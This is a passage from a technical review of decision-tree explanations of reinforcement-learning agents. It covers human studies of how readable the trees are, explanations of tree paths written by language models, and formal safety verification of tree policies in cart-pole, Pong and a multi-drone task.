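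Suppose an agent pushes right with an average probability of 0.5. The probability is 0.7 if only the pole's angle is known, 0.6 if only its turning speed is known, and 0.9 if both are known. The angle adds 0.2 when revealed first and 0.3 when revealed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. The speed's value is 0.15, and the two values add up to the full rise of 0.4.

SILVER sorts states into one group per action according to these values. It then finds states midway between two groups, where the agent should be close to switching actions, and fits a simple formula to them. With more than two actions, a state can lie near several groups, so its position is no longer enough to determine what the agent would do. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) solved this by running the trained network on each of these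 states to get its action.

Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which form 36 pairs, so the tree for that game is built from 36 states. Trees built this way can be poor copies of their teachers. On Road Runner, one matched its teacher in only 54.7 per cent of states. *ReShap* replaces the search for in-between states with plain behaviour cloning, and uses the Shapley values only to describe which features matter.

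Both projects tested their Ms. Pac-Man trees on people. Qian and Zhao recruited 30 participants with training in reinforcement learning, and *ReShap* had 50 participants. In each study, participants worked out the tree's action in four states and then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

One of *ReShap*'s questions gives a value of 6,892.5 for feature 12, 765.0 for feature 4 and 6,187.5 for feature 2. Qian and Zhao's tree tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.3, feature 4 at most 2,304.7 and feature 2 at most 6,694.6. All three are true, so the answer is action 7. Anyone who can compare numbers could answer correctly without knowing anything about the game.

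The question fits Qian and Zhao's tree, but *ReShap* presents it as being about its own, newer tree. The newer tree tests feature 13 first, and none of the four questions gives a value for it. The participants therefore either used the older tree or could not have worked out the answers. Either way, the study provides no evidence about the tree *ReShap* evaluates.

*ReShap* shows the answers, response times and trust ratings only as charts, and Qian and Zhao's main text gives no number for accuracy. Neither study compared the tree with another explanation, so even perfect scores would not show that a tree is the better choice.

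### Names, colours and shortened trees

A path is clearly easier to understand when its features have names. In *ReShap*'s lunar lander tree, one path leads to firing the main engine if the vertical speed is at most −0.05, the turning speed is at most 0.02 and the vertical speed is at most −0.1. A reader can see that the lander is falling and the engine slows it down. For Ms. Pac-Man, *ReShap* had a language model describe a path in words, but because the features were only numbered, the model could only repeat which ones were above or below their thresholds.

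*ReShap* colours each node by its most common action, using a stronger colour when more of the node's states share that action, and marks the current state's path in red. This makes the trees easier to read, but *ReShap* shows the larger trees only to a depth of three, while the reported fidelity and return are for the full trees. A reader who follows the displayed tree correctly may therefore predict a different action from the one the full tree would choose.

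If a policy depends mainly on two features, a designer can plot them on a chart and colour each region by the agent's action, so that the reader only has to find the current state. In a maze, the chart could be the map, with each square coloured by the direction the agent takes there. Such a chart might make the tree unnecessary, but none of these studies compared the two.

### Turning a path into prose

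Showing only the path taken works well when the path is short. In a search-and-rescue game, however, one path had 32 conditions, most of them about rooms without rubble or places where the agents were not. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, had a language model turn such paths into a few sentences:

1. Fit a tree to the agent with DAgger.
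2. Find the path for the current state and write each test as a plain statement, such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble".
3. Give the model these statements, the agent's action, the rules of the game and three explanations written by an expert.
4. Ask the model why the agent acted as it did.

For the path with 32 conditions, the expert explains that the engineer moves east because there is rubble two rooms away in that direction.

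The system explains an action only if the tree's action matches the agent's. The trees matched the agent in 83 to 100 per cent of states in the search-and-rescue game but in only 75 per cent in another grid world, where a quarter of the agent's actions would go unexplained.

The search-and-rescue agents followed hand-written strategies, so the researchers knew the true reason for each move. One strategy was to explore every room before clearing any rubble, and another was to clear rubble and rescue victims as soon as the agents found them. An expert checked 20 explanations by GPT-4 for each type of situation.

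In some states, both strategies lead to the same move. When the agent was exploring in these states and GPT-4 had only examples of the agent's past behaviour, all 20 of GPT-4's explanations wrongly said that the agent was trying to rescue people. When GPT-4 was given the path, 18 of 20 explanations named the right strategy.

When an exploring agent was heading for a distant room, GPT-4's explanations based on the path gave the right strategy 90 per cent of the time but the right destination only 25 per cent of the time. This is probably because the path lists only the tree's tests, which may not include where the agent is going. Newer models would probably misread fewer paths, but they could not reliably recover information that the path leaves out.

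Zhang and colleagues also measured how often the explanations contained invented information. The rate was far lower with the path than with examples of past behaviour, but the paper shows the rates only in a bar chart, without numbers.

They then tested the explanations on 29 people, mostly university students. Participants watched an agent, predicted its next move, read an explanation of its latest move and predicted again. Their predictions were significantly more accurate with the model's prose than with no explanation, with the path written out as a list, or with prose based on examples of past behaviour. The odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times as high, depending on the comparison. At those odds, someone who would otherwise be right half the time would be right 80 to 95 per cent of the time. The main text and the appendix match the ratios to the comparisons differently, but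 all three differences are significant in both. Explanations written by an expert did not lead to significantly better predictions than the model's.

When participants compared explanations directly, they showed no significant preference for the prose based on the path over the prose based on past behaviour, although their predictions were much worse with the prose based on past behaviour. In interviews, some said that an explanation had not matched the agent's strategy but that they had still liked it as much or more. A satisfaction survey alone would not have shown the difference in how well participants predicted.

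Participants also marked any information they thought was false. Their marks had no significant relation to the actual errors, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect invented information. The study is too small to settle this. The odds that participants would mark an explanation were 1.6 times as high when it contained an error, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 10, so participants may have had no ability to notice errors or a fairly good one. It would still be unwise to rely on readers to catch errors.

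### Joining the tree to goals and later actions

A language model has to guess the agent's goal from the path. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* instead takes the goal from a causal graph, a diagram of which actions affect which quantities. In the StarCraft II graph, for example, training soldiers makes the army larger, and a larger army destroys more enemy units.

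The method fits a tree with only as many leaves as the agent has actions. To explain an action, it keeps only the features tested on the path that also lie on the action's chain in the causal graph. It then adds the goal at the end of the chain. A separate neural network predicts a later action that the current one makes possible.

To explain why the agent did not take another action, the method starts with the test nearest the leaf. It moves the feature's value just past the threshold and checks whether the tree would then choose that action. For example, if the agent has three barracks and the test is "more than two barracks", the method changes the number to 1.99. The reader can then see what would have changed the decision.

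In one example, a user asks why the agent trained a soldier instead of building barracks. The answer is that the army is smaller than the optimal 18, and that training a soldier makes an attack possible, which serves the goal of destroying enemy units and buildings. The 18 is puzzling because the paper gives the army's actual size as 10 and the size that would have changed the action as 5.

Using the graph to filter the path makes explanations more sensible, but it can also hide a flaw. For example, few people would draw the opponent's height as a cause of success in Pong, so the filter could remove the test that revealed the flaw in Kohler and colleagues' Pong program.

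The user study had 90 participants. Each watched agents in three StarCraft II scenarios, one with no explanation, one with an explanation from an earlier causal method, and one with an explanation from the new method. They then predicted what the agent would do in four new clips, except in the collaborative scenario, where they chose their own next action to help the agent. The table shows the share of correct answers.

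| Scenario | No explanation | Earlier causal method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 50% or 53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a lost unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together | 46% | 50% | 81% |

The paper gives two figures for the earlier method in the first scenario. The new method was significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but significantly better than the earlier method only in the collaborative one. In the collaborative scenario, 42 per cent of participants gave the new method the top mark for understanding, compared with 19 per cent for the earlier method. Ratings and performance were consistent in this case, unlike in Zhang and colleagues' study.

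This test is more demanding than following a tree on the page, because participants had to apply what they had learned to new situations. However, no group saw explanations from the tree alone, so the improvement could come from the tree, the prediction of a later action, or both. In the collaborative scenario, people might be able to work out how to help just from knowing the agent's later action. The method also needs someone to draw a correct causal graph for each task, which *Distal Explanations* acknowledges may be impractical for larger tasks.

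### Describing an agent by its differences

People often explain behaviour by comparing it with what the listener expected. A tree can do the same if some of its leaves refer to a policy the reader already knows. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested whether this makes trees easier to use.

Participants first memorised how a player called Alice moves through a maze: up in one half, down in the other, and not at all if the way is blocked. They then saw trees that described another player, Bob. Every leaf of a complete tree showed Bob's move, while some leaves of a contrastive tree showed only that Bob does the same as Alice, so readers who reached one had to recall Alice's rule.

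Bob's policies were randomly generated rules, so participants could not guess his moves from common sense. The trees matched these rules in over 99 per cent of sampled states, so low fidelity could not distort the results. Small trees had four or five leaves, and large ones had nine or ten. Each of the 51 participants in the analysis answered eight questions about where Bob would move while the tree was visible.

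| Size of complete tree | Size of contrastive tree | Correct with complete tree | Correct with contrastive tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 86% | 80% |
| Large | Small | 84% | 92% |
| Small | Large | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Large | 90% | 80% |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. Participants were significantly faster with the complete tree when both trees were large and when only the contrastive tree was large. They also found small complete trees easier than contrastive trees of any size. Even when the contrastive tree was about half as large as the complete one, it had no significant advantage in speed, ease or accuracy.

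Having to remember Alice's rule probably cancelled out the benefit of a smaller tree. Participants had only just learned the rule, whereas a nurse who has followed the same protocol for years might find "as usual, except when the patient has a fever" easier than a full list of rules. Narayanan and colleagues also expect contrastive trees to do better against the complete tree when the complete tree is too large to follow, but they did not test this.

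### Which trees and which readers

The evidence that trees are readable is strongest for trees of about ten leaves or fewer. In Narayanan and colleagues' study, people answered about 84 per cent of questions correctly with small complete trees and 87 per cent with large ones, so doubling the size did not visibly reduce accuracy. The effect of size on performance with complete trees had a p-value of 0.048, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. With contrastive trees, the effect of size was clear. At this scale, the number of leaves therefore seems to matter less than what the reader has to remember about them.

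No participant in these studies had to read a whole tree as large as the 100-leaf tree for the power grid or the 385-leaf tree for Pong. Researchers who call such trees interpretable are assuming that results for very small trees also apply to large ones.

People made mistakes even with small trees. Participants who had passed a practice test still got about one answer in seven wrong with complete trees. Narayanan and colleagues recruited 87 people online and excluded 36 who failed to answer the practice questions correctly within two attempts. Some of the 36 may have been careless rather than unable to read a tree, but the published accuracy applies only to people who had shown they could read one.

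The other participants were also unlike the people who would rely on these explanations at work. They were mainly students, online workers and people trained in reinforcement learning. None of the studies tested doctors, grid operators or safety inspectors on agents from their own fields. Such experts know what the features mean, which could help them understand a tree, but they could also assume a familiar reason for one of the tree's tests when there is none.

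The results of a test also depend on what the tree is compared with. Silva and colleagues compared trees with a network that people had to calculate by hand, which is a weak baseline. A short formula, a coloured map or a few video clips would be a stronger one. In the StarCraft II rescue scenario, people who had only watched the agent predicted its actions correctly 62 per cent of the time.

To test more directly whether people understood the whole policy, Narayanan and colleagues also asked some participants to describe Bob's strategy in one or two sentences, with the tree in front of them. They dropped the question after the first round because it seemed unclear even to people who predicted his moves well. The wording may have been at fault, or people may be able to follow every path in a tree without being able to say what the agent is doing overall.

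## Proving properties of a tree policy

A computer can check every path in a tree with hundreds of leaves, which nobody could do by hand. It can also prove that a property holds in every state of a region, whereas test episodes cover only the states that occur in them. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) gives this as the reason for verifying agents formally, and adds that proofs become harder to obtain as policies grow.

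### Boxes and inequalities

Linear inequalities can describe the set of states that each leaf of a tree covers, whether that set is a box or, with oblique tests, a region with slanted sides.

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a cart-pole tree ever pushes left while the pole leans right by more than 0.1 radians. For each leaf that pushes left, a program takes the leaf's inequalities, adds "the angle is above 0.1", and uses a solver to check whether any state satisfies them all. If such a state exists, the solver returns it as a counterexample. If no leaf has one, this proves that the tree never pushes left at those angles, even though they cover infinitely many states.

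A tree with 50 leaves has 50 boxes, but a neural network with 50 units can have far more regions. Many networks use units that output a weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. Each combination of active and inactive units gives the network a different linear formula, and 50 units have up to $2^{50}$ combinations, or about $10^{15}$. Many of these never occur, but a solver may still have to rule out a great number of them.

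### How far a state is from a different action

One property that needs no model of the environment is robustness, which means that small changes to the state leave the action unchanged. Suppose a tree tests a position $x$ and a velocity $v$, and the current state is (0.5, 0). A leaf with a different action requires $x$ to be at most 0.3 and $v$ to be at least 0.1. To reach it, $x$ must fall by 0.2 and $v$ must rise by 0.1. If distance means the largest change in any one feature, the leaf is 0.2 away. Repeating this for every leaf with a different action and taking the smallest result gives the distance to the nearest change of action:

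$$\varepsilon(s_0) = \min_{\text{leaves with another action}}\ \min_{s\,\in\,\text{leaf}}\ \max_i |s_i - s_{0,i}|.$$

Bastani and colleagues write the search within each leaf as a maximization. This must be a mistake, because the distance in their program could then grow without limit.

"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" (2018) calculated the distance from a state to the nearest one where the policy chooses a different action, for five random states of Atari Pong. With the 769-node tree that VIPER had extracted, each state took just under 2.9 seconds, and the distances ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. Reluplex, a tool for verifying networks, was run on a network trained on the same features. It took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The larger tree from unweighted DAgger took 36 to 40 seconds per state, so extracting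 a smaller tree also made checking faster.

Robustness is a weak property, however, because a tree can choose the wrong action throughout a wide region and still be robust there. The distance also depends on the units, since it treats a change of 0.2 in position the same as a change of 0.2 in velocity.

### Proving that the agent never loses

Safety depends on where the actions lead, so a proof needs the rules of the environment as well as the tree. Bastani and colleagues did not have these rules for Atari Pong, so they built a simpler version in which a wall replaces the opponent. Their 31-node tree kept the ball in play for all 250 steps in test episodes.

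The proof that the tree policy never loses shows that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The same argument then applies from the new position, so the proof covers a game of any length. A program writes the tree and the ball's motion as linear inequalities for each of the 40 steps, adds the condition that the ball does not return, and passes everything to a solver called Z3. If no values satisfy all these constraints, the ball must return, so the tree never loses.

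Z3 found that the original tree could lose. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues traced the fault to a region where the tree chose a clearly poor action, and added one test at the top of the tree to choose a safer one. Z3 then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle by one unit, without changing the tree, also removed the fault. Every check took less than five seconds.

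Their cart-pole proof is much more limited. It shows only that the pole stays up for the first ten steps of a 200-step episode, and it replaces the equations of motion with a linear approximation that is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright. Z3 completed the proof in 1.5 seconds.

Bastani and colleagues also examined stability, which means that the system settles at its goal instead of merely avoiding failure. The usual way to prove stability is to find a quantity, similar to energy, that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and always falling. The first cart-pole tree had a perfect return, but neither it nor its teacher was stable, because the reward only required the pole to stay up. They then fitted a three-node tree, with a linear formula in each leaf, to a controller from control theory, and proved the tree stable from any state in which all four features are within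 0.03 of zero, again using an approximation of the equations.

### Beyond ten steps

Ten steps are too few to reveal many failures. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) checked six cart-pole trees with nearly perfect returns, three from VIPER and three from SYMPOL. All six passed for ten steps, but none could be proved safe for 200. One VIPER tree failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a state. Of all 21 VIPER trees they trained, 20 had at least one real failure within 200 steps.

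Their method follows whole boxes of states through time:

1. Start with a box that contains every possible starting state.
2. Cut the box wherever it crosses a border between leaves, so that each piece has one action.
3. Apply the equations of motion to each piece and draw a new box around the result.
4. Check whether any box extends into the unsafe region. If not, repeat from step 2.

Suppose the pole's angle lies between −0.05 and 0.05 in the first box, and the tree tests whether it is at most 0.02. The method cuts the box at 0.02 and moves the two pieces separately. The new boxes are slightly too large, so they include some states the agent cannot reach. The method can therefore prove that a policy is safe, but it may also report a safe policy as unsafe. The boxes can also multiply at every step, and most of the cart-pole runs ran out of memory.

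König and colleagues train the policy further on the failures. They trace each unsafe box back ten steps and start half of the new training episodes from there. On cart-pole, this raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7. The same amount of training from ordinary starting states raised it to at least 85.2, so the counterexamples account for only part of the gain. The average return fell from 496 to 423, possibly because the new training episodes lasted at most 200 steps. On mountain car, where the property was reaching the goal within 200 steps, 53 of 60 runs ended with a complete proof, compared with 46 without the counterexamples.

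A check at separate steps can miss a failure between them. A drone might be inside its safe corridor at one step and at the next, but leave it briefly in between. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, rule this out by tracking the sets of reachable states continuously. If no new states appear, the proof extends to unlimited time. They proved that a five-node tree keeps a pole balanced forever. König and colleagues compare their cart-pole results only with the earlier ten-step proofs and leave out this one, which has no time limit but covers a much smaller tree.

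Schilling and colleagues report two different times for checking a 177-node tree that controls a simulated drone, 84 seconds in one place and 6.5 minutes in another. Both are faster than an earlier proof for the network the tree copied. That proof had to divide the starting states into 16 groups and took 10 to 59 minutes for each.

Trees also have the disadvantage that their actions can change abruptly at a border, whereas a network with continuous outputs usually gives similar actions in similar states. The program therefore has to keep splitting its sets of states. Schilling and colleagues found that border crossings affected the difficulty of verification more than the number of nodes did. They could not verify a tree for the swing-up version of cart-pole. They also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every system controlled by a tree, whether it stays safe over unlimited time, even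 if each action only moves the state at a fixed rate. With a time limit, the problem is solvable, but the worst cases are still extremely hard.

### Checking several trees at once

Vasic and colleagues repeated the ten-step cart-pole proof for MoËT, whose gate picks one of several trees, called experts. The gate's formula contains exponentials, which solvers handle badly. But the expert with the largest exponential also has the largest weighted sum, so the hard version of the gate reduces to comparing weighted sums. All the policies passed. Checking took 5.5 to 11.7 seconds with two experts and up to 336 seconds with eight, and the number of experts affected the time more than their depth did.

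Ensembles that add their trees' outputs are harder to verify, because the action depends on a combination of leaves. Schubert and Höller (2026), in *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, tested several ways of checking 30 such policies, each with 5 to 30 trees, on planning problems. They found 28 safe and one unsafe. Some policies took less than a second to check and others more than an hour. No method settled the last one within the limits of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory, although one ruled out any failure in the first 28 steps.

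### Drones that send each other messages

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, from June 2026, applies these ideas to a team of five simulated drones, which have 200 steps to capture three targets on a 20 × 20 grid. Each drone can send nearby drones one of 128 messages. The researchers fitted a tree to each drone's network. Fidelity was 78.2 per cent with the drones' raw observations as features. With 50 hand-designed features, it was 97.9 per cent at depth 15 and 98.3 per cent at depth 20.

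The model checker PRISM then calculated the probabilities of 18 properties. Sixteen met their targets, including all five safety properties. The table compares six of the results with estimates from 10,000 simulated episodes of the original networks.

| Property | Target | Trees, calculated | Networks, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Boundary violation | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
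| Safe separation throughout | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| At least one target captured | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| All targets captured in 200 steps | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The two failures were capturing all the targets and dividing up roles, which the trees achieved with a probability of 68.8 per cent, below the required 75. The first failure contradicts another result in the study, which lists "at least three targets captured" as met with a probability of at least 70 per cent. There are only three targets and every episode ends by step 200, so the two properties describe the same event.

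PRISM's calculation is exact, but it uses an approximate model. A full model of five drones would be too large, so PRISM checks each pair separately and adds up the collision probabilities. It represents the other drones by their average behaviour, measured in 1,000 episodes. The study acknowledges that its results are not guaranteed upper limits. It estimates that errors in this average behaviour could raise the collision probability for seven drones by up to 1.68 percentage points, yet says the total would remain well below the 1 per cent limit. These claims contradict each other, because an error of 1.68 points would exceed the limit by itself.

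These trees have about 1,800 tests or more each, so they suit a model checker but are too large for a person to read. The study suggests that human auditors look only at small parts of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to collision-prone situations.

### What a surrogate's proof says about its teacher

A property proved for a surrogate tree also holds for its teacher if both choose the same action in every state the tree can reach from the starting states, because they then follow the same paths. If they differ in even one of those states, the teacher may enter states that the proof doesn't cover.

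A fault in a tree policy is not necessarily present in the network it was extracted from. In the simplified Pong game, the tree missed the ball in a case where the network did not. Bastani and colleagues add that they had no way of knowing whether the network had other faults. The proof for the repaired tree doesn't rule them out, because it covers only the tree.

High fidelity gives a limit on the difference, but usually a useless one. If the tree and teacher disagree in a share $\epsilon$ of states and an episode lasts $H$ steps, the drone study gives the bound

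$$P_{\text{teacher}}(\text{failure}) \le P_{\text{tree}}(\text{failure}) + H\epsilon.$$

With 200 steps and 2.1 per cent disagreement, the added term is 4.2, or 420 per cent. This exceeds 100 per cent, so the bound does not limit the collision probability. Guaranteeing a collision probability below 1 per cent this way would require the tree to disagree with its teacher in no more than about one decision in 28,600. The requirement is stricter for a team, because any of the five drones might disagree.

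The researchers therefore relied on simulation to judge the networks. Only 7 per cent of the disagreements occurred when drones were close to colliding, which helps to explain why the collision figures were similar. This evidence is useful, but it comes from simulation and is not a proof about the networks.

The simplest solution is to let the verified tree control the system. The proof then applies to the agent in use, provided that the model of the environment is right. Another is to make the tree exactly equivalent to the network. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) does this for networks that choose from a fixed set of actions. The tree first tests which of the network's units are active. Each action's score is then a linear formula, and the remaining tests compare the scores to find the highest. The program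 leaves out any test whose result follows from earlier ones.

The network can then keep controlling the agent while the solver checks the tree, and any proof applies to both. Checking the tree was up to 21 times faster than checking the network on mountain car and twice as fast on cart-pole. But every test in the tree is a weighted sum derived from the network's units, so the tree is probably no easier for a person to understand than the network.
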